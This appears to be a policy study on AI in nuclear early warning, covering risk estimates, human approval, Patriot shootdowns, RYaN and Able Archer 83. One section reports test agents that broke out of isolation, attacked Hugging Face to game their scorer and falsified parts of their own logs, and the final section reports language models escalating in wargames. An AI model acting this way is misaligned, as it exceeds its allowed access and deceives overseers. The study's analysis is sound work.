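The rate of wrongful approval could rise even if nobody became less careful. Suppose that half of the original false alarms were so obvious that no leader would have acted on them, and that leaders wrongly approved a launch in 2 per cent of the rest. The average is 1 per cent, as before. If the AI removes only the obvious false alarms, the rate rises to 2 per cent, and the risk is still 5 in 10,000 (0.25 × 0.02 × 0.1) even though staff see half as many false alarms. Developers should therefore report which false alarms a model removes as well as how many.

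### Estimating the inputs

The frequency of false alarms is the easiest input to estimate. The four threat assessment conferences of 1979 and 1980 amount to about 2.3 a year. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 0.6 to 6 a year, and the equipment has changed since then.

The chance of wrongful approval is much harder to estimate. No leader has ever launched on a false alarm. By the 3/n rule, we would need about 300 serious false alarms without a launch to show with 95 per cent confidence that the chance of a launch on any one of them is below 1 per cent. At one serious false alarm every two years, that would take 600 years.

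An average can also hide when most of the risk occurs. Suppose nine out of ten false alarms come in calm periods, when the chance of wrongful approval is 0.1 per cent, and one in ten comes in a crisis, when the chance is 10 per cent. The average is still about 1 per cent, but more than 90 per cent of the risk comes from crises. Peacetime trials of an AI would reveal little about the risk in a crisis.

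The figure for later checks probably overstates how well they work in the American system. It implies that they stop nine out of ten wrongful orders, but almost nothing in the launch procedure described earlier can stop a president's order, though new radar data might arrive in time to change the president's mind. If nothing stopped the order, the risk without AI would be 50 in 10,000 a year instead of 5.

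Reactor engineers have an easier task because they can collect failure records for similar pumps and valves from many power stations, and a pump does not usually face an opponent looking for an input that will make it fail. A model does face such an opponent, and its developers may replace it with a new version whose failure rate nobody knows. Saltini and Pan accept some of these limits, noting that the method deals poorly with human and organisational failings and that reactor regulators still require layers of backup safeguards. They also concede that states may find the risk impossible to estimate with confidence, or may decide that even 1 in 10 million is too high. They think trying would still be worthwhile because it would show that a promise of human control is not enough.

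Their strongest point is that a state that has never tried to trace these chains of failure has no basis for calling its system safe. But a single number could give false comfort. If each of the three inputs could be ten times too high or too low, the risk without AI could be anything from 5 in 10 million a year to one launch every two years. Missile forces have gone some six decades without a mistaken launch, which makes the top of that range implausible, but by the 3/n rule this record shows only that the yearly chance is below about 5 per cent. The limit also covers only the "never" half of the always/never demand. A state could meet the limit by switching off its warning system, so it would need a second limit for missed attacks.

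Comparing two designs is easier than measuring the risk of either. In the example, AI raises the risk by half whether later checks fail 10 or 90 per cent of the time, as long as it does not affect those checks. An assessor then needs to know only how much the AI changes the other inputs. Halving the number of false alarms reduces the risk only if the rate of wrongful approval less than doubles. Researchers could test this by recording how often warning officers in a simulator mistake a false alarm for a real attack. Detecting a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would take roughly 800 simulated false alarms with the AI and 800 without it. The results would still be uncertain, because officers know that a simulation cannot start a war, and a president is unlikely to take part in hundreds of them.

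The limit is also more reliable for rejecting a design than for approving one. In the example, the system without AI exceeds the limit of 1 in 10 million by a factor of 5,000. Even if all three inputs were ten times too pessimistic, it would still be five times over the limit. Better software alone is unlikely to close that gap. Lin notes that a state could reduce the danger from false warnings by giving up the silo-based missiles that create pressure to launch on warning, though he takes no position on whether the United States should do so.

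## Keeping human approval from becoming a formality

In the risk estimates above, the chance that a leader wrongly approves a launch mattered as much as the number of false alarms. Requiring human approval lowers that chance only if the person can tell a real attack from a false one. Bayes' rule offers a way to measure this. Each approval multiplies the odds that the attack is real by

chance of approving a real warning / chance of approving a false one.

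Suppose that a warning is equally likely to be real or false. (As before, numbers without a named source are illustrative.) If an officer approves 95 per cent of real warnings and 5 per cent of false ones, the ratio of the two rates is 19, and an approved warning has a 95 per cent chance of being real. If another officer approves 99 per cent of real warnings and 90 per cent of false ones, the ratio is 1.1 and the chance is only about 52 per cent, so this officer's approval is a formality.

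Time pressure can bring the ratio close to 1, because someone with only seconds to decide can do little more than repeat what the screen shows. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* argues that it is unclear what human control means once decisions move so fast that leaders need AI to keep up. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) reports that the head of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission and helped it interpret large amounts of data. The association warns that the speed of these tools could weaken oversight of war plans as well as of the final decision.

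The person may also have no way to check the machine. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, recalled serving as a young watch officer in South Korea in the early 2000s. When something on her screen seemed to be coming south from North Korea, she thought a war was starting. A more experienced colleague knew that few sensors were available at that time of day and how they tended to malfunction, so Schneider could distrust one part of the picture and still use the rest. With today's many sensors, she thinks she would have to believe everything or nothing. She also worries that developers build AI to inspire confidence, so an enemy's deception could leave an officer certain of something false.

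### Two Patriot shootdowns, 2003

Patriot is an American system that shoots down missiles and aircraft. In semi-automatic mode it fires only if an operator authorises it, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on 22 March. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) gives this account:

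1. The Tornado's transponder, which answers coded queries from friendly forces, had failed. The likeliest cause was a power fault that the cockpit instruments did not show.
2. As the aircraft descended, its path matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The criteria were very broad because they covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq had.
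3. The screen showed a missile heading straight for the Patriot battery. An encrypted query to the aircraft brought no reply, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted query.
4. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and could not see the wider air picture.
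5. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired.

People made this decision, but they added almost no check because they relied on the same missing reply that the computer had already counted as a sign of a hostile missile. One broken transponder therefore misled both. The Ministry of Defence found that crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on identifying false alarms. A short delay would probably have saved the aircraft, because the computer would have reclassified it as its path changed. US investigators found that the crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004).

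The second shootdown happened after commanders had added a safeguard. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how they left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. Then radar interference created a false ballistic missile on the screen. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. But because the batteries were still in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor found no missile, picked up a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and shot it down.

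A single command had prepared the launchers and removed the last barrier to firing. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley, an Army psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot, considered the recommendation unfair and a case of hindsight bias.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic procedures were better suited to a heavy missile attack than to the war in which it was used. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, while Patriot engaged only nine enemy missiles, so even a very low error rate could kill allied crews. The board recommended giving operators more control.

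Giving operators more control helps only if they can use it. Hawley writes that the Army cut crews' experience and training after Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, and that a system with a poorly trained crew is "a de facto fully automated system". He also doubts that people can stay alert through long periods when nothing happens. Since 2003 the Army has taught crews to question the computer's classifications, but it has not made training much longer. The Air Force also barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission. That made another mistake less likely, but permission could have come too late to stop a real missile.

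Militaries still misidentify targets. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* describes how an American ship shot down an American fighter in December 2024 after mistaking it for a Houthi missile.

### Experiments on AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds, each person judged ten times whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, with seven or ten seconds for each judgment. In most rounds, they then received advice they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described the adviser as well tested.

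People with a little knowledge of AI relied on it most. The estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20 per cent for those with the least background in AI, rose to a peak of 25 per cent for those with somewhat more, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. People who did badly during practice also changed their answers more often. These figures measure reliance, which includes sensible corrections as well as automation bias.

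Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the test in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time and the comparison group 9.0 per cent. Those percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds with wrong advice only, the researchers estimated rates of about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and knowledge of AI.

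Both groups seemed to reject correct advice much more often, in about 44 and 45 per cent of the same rounds. These figures are probably too high. The cadets' results cover 516 rounds, close to the total number of easier rounds in which they would have received any AI advice. The analysis therefore seems to include rounds in which the cadet and the AI already agreed, and to count a cadet who kept a correct answer as having rejected good advice.

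The cadets' lower rate of automation bias is encouraging, but the experiment cannot show that military training caused it. The cadets were volunteers, scored 77 per cent in practice compared with the public's 52 per cent, and took the test three years after the public did. Real warning systems may also produce more automation bias than these tests did, because operators get little practice in catching the mistakes of an AI that is almost always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

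### The case for trusting the machine more

People can also wrongly overrule a machine. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, overruled the system. Petrov was right to disbelieve his computer, so a rule of always trusting people, or always trusting machines, would have failed in one of these cases.

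Patriot's record also supports some automation. It engaged all nine Iraqi missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the Defense Science Board judged eight engagements successful and the ninth probably successful. Hawley accepts that missile interception is too fast and complex for people to control directly. But this argument does not apply to nuclear launch, because retaliation, unlike an interceptor, cannot save the people under an incoming missile.

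A stronger argument is that AI could give people more time to think. Agahi points out that analysts may be unable to process the growing volume of sensor data quickly enough in a crisis. If software cut three minutes from that work, a president with six minutes to decide could have nine. But procedures would have to keep the deadline the same, or commanders might use the extra time to launch sooner.

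Horowitz and Kahn found that knowledge of AI can also help people use its advice well. They looked at people who had done badly during practice and then changed an answer because of the AI. Among those who knew least about AI, only about half of the changes were corrections, roughly what they would have achieved by blindly following advice that was right half the time. Among those who knew most, nearly 70 per cent were corrections.

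### Players who chose to automate

Leaders may also remove human approval on purpose. Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (*Hacking Nuclear Stability*, 2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional nuclear state in a territorial dispute with an equally strong neighbour. The researchers told some teams that the enemy could probably use a cyberattack to cut off their ability to launch, and told others that their own side could do this to the enemy, that both sides could, or that neither could.

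No team used nuclear weapons when its own command system was vulnerable and it could not attack the enemy's, even after the enemy invaded and considered a nuclear strike. Among teams that could attack the enemy's command system and were not vulnerable themselves, 21 per cent used nuclear weapons. Fear of losing control therefore seemed to make players more cautious about striking first.

But it also led some teams to give up control. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders" to its nuclear forces. Another wanted to move its command system to "an autonomous level". A third told lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, so a cyberattack alone could have started a nuclear war.

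Some teams in the game chose automation, but Schneider and colleagues do not report how many, so the game does not establish how common the temptation is. They also deliberately made the vulnerability more severe than a real one was likely to be. Most players were not nuclear specialists, and no opponent responded to their plans.

The players' choices suggest that a rule requiring human approval needs protection from the leaders it is meant to restrain. Designers could make automatic launch require new hardware that leaders could not install during a crisis. They could also reduce the fear that makes automation attractive. In her interview with Texas National Security Review, Schneider suggests that a state unwilling to give more people control could add different kinds of communication links, such as satellite and line-of-sight radio.

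### Designing approval that adds a check

One option is to show officers the raw evidence and have them record their own judgement before they see the model's verdict. Suppose an officer working alone would accept 5 per cent of the false attacks that a model reports. If the officer sees the verdict first and half the time accepts it without checking the evidence, the share rises to about 53 per cent. However, this option takes time and requires staff who can read raw data. It is also only a partial remedy, because participants in both experiments answered before they saw the advice and some still abandoned correct answers. Kahn and colleagues cite research showing that the most effective designs make users check the output for themselves. Explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust.

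A display can also show where sources disagree, since this helped officers recognise the false alarm of June 1980. Listing each sensor's known faults beside its reading would give a new officer some of the knowledge that Schneider's colleague had. But with dozens of sensors, some will usually disagree, and staff may learn to ignore the disagreements. An enemy could also jam one sensor to create doubt and delay.

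A model could also flag unfamiliar inputs instead of classifying them, provided that staff never treat a flag as confirmation of an attack. The drawback is that people would then receive the hardest cases, possibly after months of letting the model handle the easy ones. Operators should help design the displays for these flags from the beginning. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, argues that developers who wait until final testing to consult operators often produce confusing interfaces that they can no longer fundamentally change.

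A small separate team with its own link to the sensors could also have the job of arguing that each warning is false. People generally blame harmful inaction less than equally harmful action, according to research that Kahn and colleagues cite. But a warning officer's job is to pass on warnings, so the officer may fear that hesitating will look like a failure of duty. The team's members would not have that fear, because doubting warnings would be their duty. Leaders might stop listening to a team that always gives the same answer, so it should have to point to specific evidence, such as a radar that should have detected the missiles by now and has not, and admit when it has none.

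Another choice is to require several officers to confirm a warning as an attack, but let any one of them block it. Suppose three officers must agree, and each wrongly accepts 10 per cent of false warnings and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of real ones. If they judge independently, only 1 false warning in 1,000 gets through, but they block about 14 per cent of real ones. An objection could therefore trigger a quick second look instead of ending the process. The extra approvals add little if all three officers read the same screen. The power to stop is also not enough by itself. Patriot's automatic mode let an operator stop an engagement, but did not require anyone to approve it.

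Giving the leader more time could help more than any of these changes, as long as new evidence arrives in that time. The Tornado's changing path would have been such evidence. A state whose forces and chain of command can survive an attack can gain this time by giving up launch on warning.

### Drills with planted false warnings

An auditor can test whether human approval adds a check by planting false warnings in drills and counting how often staff reject them. The drills also need accurate warnings of simulated attacks, because staff who rejected every warning would get a perfect score on the false ones.

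| Crew | Approves real attacks | Approves false warnings | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 95% | 5% | 19 |
| Deferential | 99% | 90% | 1.1 |
| Over-sceptical | 40% | 1% | 40 |

The over-sceptical crew has the highest ratio but misses most attacks, so an auditor has to set limits for both kinds of error, and should do so before the drills begin.

A useful programme would include the following:

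1. Use a simulator with the real displays but no connection to the live network, to avoid a repeat of the 1979 alarm.
2. Plant several kinds of error, such as a confident but wrong AI verdict, a corrupted missile count and a harmless rocket launch.
3. Include real attacks that the AI misses. The aircraft experiments tested only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they failed to act when a machine stayed silent.
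4. Give similar crews the same scenarios with and without the AI's verdict. If they approve 5 per cent of false warnings without it and 30 per cent with it, the AI is weakening their judgement.
5. Switch the AI off for whole sessions to see whether staff can still do the work.
6. Vary the share of real attacks without telling the crews, so that they cannot score well by guessing.

A few sessions with planted false warnings are enough to show that approval has become a formality, since a crew that approves nine out of ten has clearly failed. Showing that a crew is reliable takes longer, because even if it approves only 5 out of 100, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 11 per cent.

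A good score in any simulation may not predict behaviour in a real crisis. Planting false warnings in the live system would be more realistic but far too dangerous, because officers might dismiss a real attack as a test or put forces on alert over a fake one. Auditors can make the simulator more demanding by testing crews late in a long shift, with noise, missing data and a superior asking for an answer. They should also check how commanders grade routine exercises, because crews graded mainly on speed will learn to approve quickly.

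## How rival automated systems could misread each other

Drills show how officers handle their own side's false warnings. In a real crisis, they would also have to interpret an opponent whose forces were moving and who was trying to interpret them. An algorithmic misunderstanding is a misreading of an opponent's acts or intentions that an automated system produces or strengthens. No public record exists of one between nuclear-armed states that involved machine learning, so any account of how it would unfold is partly conjecture. The closest historical case is RYaN, a Soviet programme of the early 1980s whose name abbreviates the Russian for "nuclear missile attack".

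### The RYaN programme

RYaN's computer compared the power of the two sides, while intelligence officers abroad looked for signs of a Western first strike. Popular accounts often describe RYaN as a computer that looked for those signs itself. The main American source on both is *The Soviet "War Scare"* (1990), a review by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board that stayed secret until 2015.

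In the mid-1970s the KGB, the Soviet security service, developed a computer model that measured Soviet power as a percentage of American power. It contained about 40,000 weighted elements, reportedly based on the military, political and economic factors that Soviet experts thought had decided the Second World War. Its designers considered the Soviet Union safe from a first strike at 60 percent, though they preferred 70. By 1984 the score was 45 percent. If it fell below 40, the KGB and the military would tell political leaders that they could no longer guarantee the country's security.

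The model was based on the assumption that the United States might attack if it gained decisive superiority, so American economic growth could move the score closer to the alarm level even if no bombers moved. A partly censored passage in the review mentions a Soviet attack within weeks of the score falling below 40. But the Advisory Board found no sign that military plans depended on the model, and could not tell how much it influenced the Soviet leaders in the Politburo.

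A fixed trigger would have been very dangerous. Suppose the true score was 45 and each monthly figure had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. (These error figures are illustrative, as are all numbers below without a named source.) Each figure would then have about a 16 per cent chance of falling below 40, and the chance of at least one false crossing in a year would be about 87 per cent.

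KGB officers abroad had orders to report anything that might precede an attack, including movements of gold and money on Wall Street. From February 1983, the London office had to report every two weeks even if it had found nothing new. Its political officers did not believe that an attack was imminent, but they sent what Moscow asked for. In March 1984, they took a story about a cruise missile exercise from a British newspaper and sent it as a top-priority cable. Moscow praised their report on a local campaign for blood donors because blood drives were on its list of warning signs. The Advisory Board describes a cycle in which worried leaders demanded more reports and the reports made them more worried.

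It is doubtful how much of this system was working during the NATO exercise Able Archer 83, in November 1983. The KGB set up a division to monitor the signs only in July 1984, and was still deciding how to organise it when a KGB general named Shapkin met East German intelligence, according to *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984). The KGB's *Indicators to Recognize Adversarial Preparations for a Surprise Nuclear Missile Attack* (1984) is dated a year after the exercise. A KGB catalogue from 1984–85 had 292 entries, some about activity in places such as the White House car park, according to the Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War*.

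Shapkin warned the East Germans that computer projects like theirs might never be completed. He also saw a flaw in relying on long lists of signs, because about a third of Western nuclear forces were always at high readiness and a real attack might not produce all of the listed preparations.

### Able Archer 83

Able Archer was NATO's yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. The 1983 exercise ran from 7 to 11 November and had several new features. Messages moved imaginary forces from normal readiness through each stage of alert, and some American aircraft taxied out of their hangars with realistic dummy warheads. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that the wider series of exercises had included an airlift of 19,000 soldiers to Europe under radio silence.

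The Soviet response was unusually large. Aircraft flew more than 36 intelligence missions, helicopters carried nuclear weapons from storage to the units that would use them, and the air force stopped most other flights from 4 to 10 November, probably to keep aircraft ready for combat. The flights stopped before Able Archer 83 began, so Soviet commanders were responding to something they expected. Some histories date the exercise from 2 November, but Unredacted's *Able Archer 83 Less Frightening Than Many Have Claimed* (2017) corrects that date using an American after-action report.

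Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, noticed the activity and advised against raising the American alert. The Advisory Board thought this decision was right but partly lucky, because nobody had told him that Soviet leaders might fear an attack. An article in War on the Rocks gives a less dramatic reading of Perroots's own memo. He had told his commander that the Soviet activity was probably a reaction to the exercise and that there was too little evidence to justify a higher alert.

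Historians disagree about how close the exercise came to causing a war. The Advisory Board had "little doubt" that it genuinely worried the Soviets, and thought that some of their forces were preparing to pre-empt or answer a NATO strike, though it acknowledged that American intelligence had seen no large-scale preparations for war. In *The War Scare That Wasn't*, the historian Simon Miles used archives from across the former Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, and concluded that leaders never took the exercise for an attack. He quotes Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, telling his East German counterpart in July 1981 that the United States was preparing for war but "not willing to start a war". Two months earlier, however, Andropov had told a KGB conference that an American first strike was possible, according to the Advisory Board.

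The evidence best supports a middle position. No document shows that the Politburo expected an attack that week, and Miles is right that Western sources alone cannot establish what it believed. But American intelligence released in 2021 indicates that the commander of a Soviet air army ordered his units to prepare for the immediate use of nuclear weapons. The main danger was probably an accident or clash involving units on alert, rather than a decision in Moscow to strike first.

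American analysts also misread the Soviets. In two 1984 estimates, they stated confidently that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war. The Advisory Board wanted analysts to give each plausible explanation two weights, one for how likely it was and one for the harm if they wrongly rejected it. For example, if there was a 20 per cent chance that the Soviet fear of war was real, and ignoring a real fear would do 100 units of harm, then ignoring it had an expected harm of 20. If taking propaganda seriously would do 5 units of harm, then taking the fear seriously had an expected harm of only 4 (0.8 × 5). With these numbers, analysts who thought the fear was probably fake should still have advised caution.

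### Six kinds of misreading

Modern software could process far more data than the KGB's officers did and repeat their errors much faster. The table lists six ways this could happen.

| Misreading | Cause | Path to a false belief | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exercise or dispersal looks like preparation for attack | Units leave their bases in both cases | Software counts many effects of one exercise as separate evidence | The estimate jumps when an announced exercise begins |
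| A conventional strike or cyber intrusion looks like the start of a nuclear attack | One satellite, radar or network serves both kinds of force | Its loss counts as evidence of attack and removes data that could disprove it | The estimate rises although no sensor has detected a launch |
| Each side reacts to the other's reactions | Both sides' software treats a higher alert as a threat | One side's precaution becomes the other's warning | Alert levels rise in turn with no outside event |
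| A forged message, recording or sensor reading looks genuine | Software does not track where a report began | Copies arrive by several routes and seem to confirm each other | Several reports share one origin |
| A threat meant to prevent war looks like a plan to start one | Developers label past events according to their own country's idea of deterrence | The model applies those labels to a country that thinks differently | Forecasts about one country keep failing in the same direction |
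| A simulated scenario becomes the expected one | Planners rehearse the same few cases | Invented crises shape the starting estimate | Nobody can trace the estimate to an observation |

Events in the autumn of 1983 show how ordinary activity can resemble preparation for war. Soviet intelligence noticed tighter security at American bases and more coded messages between Washington and London. The bases had tightened security after the bombing of a Marine barracks in Beirut, and the messages were about the American invasion of Grenada, a former British colony.

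Software can overestimate the chance of an attack by treating related warning signs as independent. Suppose that ten signs are each three times as likely before an attack as at other times. If they were independent, seeing all ten would multiply the odds of an attack by 3¹⁰, or about 59,000. On a crisis day, this would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack to 98 per cent. But a single exercise can produce all ten signs at once. Together they then provide little more evidence than one sign, which would raise the chance to only about 0.3 per cent. Developers can check for this error by running the model on past exercises left out of its training data.

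Systems shared by nuclear and conventional forces create a different statistical problem. Suppose an enemy would disable a certain satellite before 90 per cent of nuclear attacks, and the satellite fails on one day in 1,000 in peacetime. Losing it in peacetime multiplies the odds of a nuclear attack by 900. During a conventional war, an enemy might attack the same satellite on 30 per cent of days just to disrupt conventional forces, so losing it would multiply the odds by only 3. If the satellite were lost during that war, a model trained on peacetime data would raise a one-in-a-thousand chance of nuclear attack to about 47 per cent, when the correct figure would be about 0.3 per cent.

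No public case shows software mistaking an accidental failure for an attack, but accidental failures do occur in nuclear networks. The badly installed circuit card that cut off contact with 50 American missiles in 2010 could have looked like sabotage if it had failed during a crisis. States can reduce the danger by putting nuclear communications on separate satellites and networks, though this costs more and shows an enemy which satellites and networks matter most.

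Reactions to reactions can grow even if neither side wants a war. Suppose that state A raises its alert by *a* steps for each step it sees B take, and that B responds to A by *b* steps. One precaution by B comes back to B as *ab* further steps, then (*ab*)², and so on. If *ab* is less than 1, B's total rise is

1 + *ab* + (*ab*)² + … = 1/(1 − *ab*).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the total is about 1.3 steps, and if both are 0.9, it is about 5.3. If both are 1.1, each round is 21 per cent larger than the last, and the increases double in about four rounds. Leaders have about four days to notice before that doubling if staff take a day over each round, but only about an hour if software on both sides completes a round in 15 minutes. Automation can therefore make the cycle more dangerous even if neither side becomes more aggressive. But one side can stop the cycle alone, as Perroots in effect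 did by setting *a* to zero.

Deception intended for another purpose can still reach a warning system. The FBI told the Advisory Board that American agencies had sometimes used double agents to pass along material that could imply an intention to strike first, which was exactly what their opponent was searching for. Today, someone could also forge a recording of a general ordering an attack. If software transcribes the recording and merges the text with other reports, analysts lose the sound quality and origin that might have exposed the forgery. The London office's cable had a similar defect, because it reached Moscow without the label "newspaper".

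In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Zatsepina (2026) uses Russia as an example to examine how different ideas of deterrence could mislead AI. Russian doctrine treats deterrence as continuous in peace and war. It combines military and non-military pressure, including deliberate ambiguity and threats to escalate early. A Western AI model might therefore mistake a Russian threat meant to stop a conflict for preparation to use nuclear weapons. Zatsepina presents this as a conceptual argument and makes no claim about AI in Russia's actual nuclear system.

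RYaN is older evidence for the same problem. Its computer model described America with factors drawn from the Soviet experience of the Second World War. Soviet planners also thought that the American Pershing II missile could fly 2,500 kilometres and reach the Moscow area from West Germany, but its range was about 1,800 kilometres. More computing power would not have corrected either assumption. A state could have separate teams build models from rival assumptions and show leaders where the results differ.

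Rehearsals can also shape what people expect. Warsaw Pact exercises always showed NATO using a large training manoeuvre to launch an attack before its forces were fully ready, so Able Archer resembled a scenario that Soviet officers had rehearsed many times. Generative AI could produce thousands of such scenarios. If 3,000 of 10,000 simulated crises end in attack because planners chose dramatic cases, the 30 per cent reflects those choices rather than the real likelihood of attack. Analysts should keep simulated cases out of any data used to estimate how often attacks happen.

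### An intrusion that nobody ordered

AI agents can now attack a computer system without a person ordering it. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the evaluation organisation METR, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated on a message board they had set up, and about 700 joined the attack. Many had accidentally received impossible tasks and were looking for a way to fool the automatic scorer. They joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assignments.

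The target was a company, but if similar agents entered a network that served another state's nuclear forces, their government would have to show quickly that it had not ordered an attack. The Hugging Face investigation suggests this would be hard. The attack began on 11 July, and METR published its findings on 26 August, after its team had spent six days at OpenAI with the company's cooperation. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* relayed OpenAI's early account that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test. METR later concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked.

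Logs would help but could not settle the matter. The agents had researched how to falsify their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated contained small falsified passages. Some activity was missing from the data, and investigators had so much material that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A foreign government would also worry that the state accused of the attack might have edited the logs before handing them over.

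A guilty government would also blame its software, so a denial proves almost nothing. Evidence is useful to the extent that an innocent state is more likely to provide it than a guilty one. The best early evidence is action that a guilty government would be reluctant to take because it would lose its access to the victim's systems. The accused government could shut down the agents, tell the victim which systems they had entered, and hand over any passwords they had taken. The victim could check some of this within hours, though a clever attacker might give up one way in and keep another.

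Longer-term proof would have to be prepared in advance. Companies could send copies of their logs to an independent body as the agents work, so that neither the agents nor the government could rewrite them later. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones. Governments would also need to know which tests could reach outside networks and who could stop them at night. Even good records might not satisfy the victim, because they could show that nobody in the company gave the order but could not rule out that an intelligence service had arranged for the agents to escape.

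### A timed scenario

In this invented scenario, two nuclear-armed states, A and B, are fighting a limited conventional war. B's software estimates the chance that A is about to launch a nuclear attack. B has fail-safe defaults, but its policy also allows launch on warning.

| Hours and minutes | What happens | B's estimate | Does a fail-safe default stop a launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | A begins an announced exercise, and its mobile missiles leave their bases | 15% | Not yet needed |
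| 1:30 | B disperses its missiles as a precaution, and A raises its real alert in response | 35% | No, because people gave valid orders to disperse |
| 3:00 | AI agents from a company in A enter a B ground station that carries ordinary and nuclear communications; B shuts it down, and one missile unit loses contact | 35% | **Yes.** Silence leaves the missiles unlaunched |
| 3:05 | B's software treats the outage as an attempt to blind B | 80% | **Yes.** The estimate cannot ready a weapon |
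| 3:20 | A fires six conventional missiles at an air base, and B's satellites correctly detect them | 97% | **Yes.** Detection alone cannot launch anything |
| 3:24 | Officers brief B's leader, who believes that the missiles are nuclear | 97% | No, because a default cannot correct a belief |
| 3:26 | The leader gives a valid launch order | 97% | **No.** The order is genuine |
| 3:28 | Crews authenticate the order and launch | 97% | **No.** The system is working as designed |
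| 3:32 | Conventional warheads hit the air base | – | Too late |

A fail-deadly system might have begun moving towards retaliation at 3:00, when the unit lost contact. B's defaults prevented that, but they could not prevent a mistaken launch 28 minutes later. A second kind of sensor would not have helped either, since the missiles were real and only their warheads were in doubt.

If B had required confirmation of a nuclear explosion before launching, as Soviet planners normally did, it would have discovered the mistake at 3:32. But B could safely wait only if its weapons and chain of command could survive a first strike. A could also have avoided using a type of missile that can carry nuclear or conventional warheads. A telephone call about the agents might have helped after 3:00, but only if somebody in A's government knew what the agents had done.

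This particular scenario needs a long run of bad luck, which is a fair objection to it. If it depended on five independent misfortunes, each with a one-in-five chance, all five would occur in only about one such war in 3,000. The risk of a mistaken order is higher than that, because each misfortune makes the next more likely and many other chains of events could end with the same order.

### Would leaders believe the software?

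Sceptics can argue that leaders would discount such signals, and there is good evidence for this from 1983. KGB officers in London did not believe in the attack preparations they were looking for. Perroots saw nuclear forces on alert and guessed correctly that they were reacting to an exercise. If Miles is right, the Politburo also remained calm, even though its intelligence services had warned of a surprise attack for two years. Leaders know that a nuclear launch could destroy their own country, so they have good reason to doubt a computer's probability estimate.

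Some scholars think AI could prevent misreadings. Zatsepina summarises their proposals, which include analysing an opponent's moves faster and running simulations to help leaders understand its motives and red lines. She replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which rivals rarely have. Her view seems too pessimistic about some uses. A state doesn't need its opponent's trust to have software list three innocent explanations for a troop movement, or check whether five reports came from the same newspaper.

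The sceptics' evidence is weaker for a fast crisis, because Perroots had days to watch the exercise, while the leader in the scenario had two minutes after the briefing. Doubts can also be lost before reports reach the leader. The London officers were sceptical, but their cables did not say so, and a model that combined thousands of similar reports could not have taken such doubts into account. A reporting system should therefore require each officer to state how much they believe a report, and show that judgement to the leader next to the model's estimate.

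## What simulated crises show about language models

Researchers study how large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, might judge an opponent by having them play out invented crises. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five models act as countries in a wargame. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Stanford HAI (2024), a university institute, noted in its summary of the study that the most escalatory model was the only one not trained on people's ratings of its answers.

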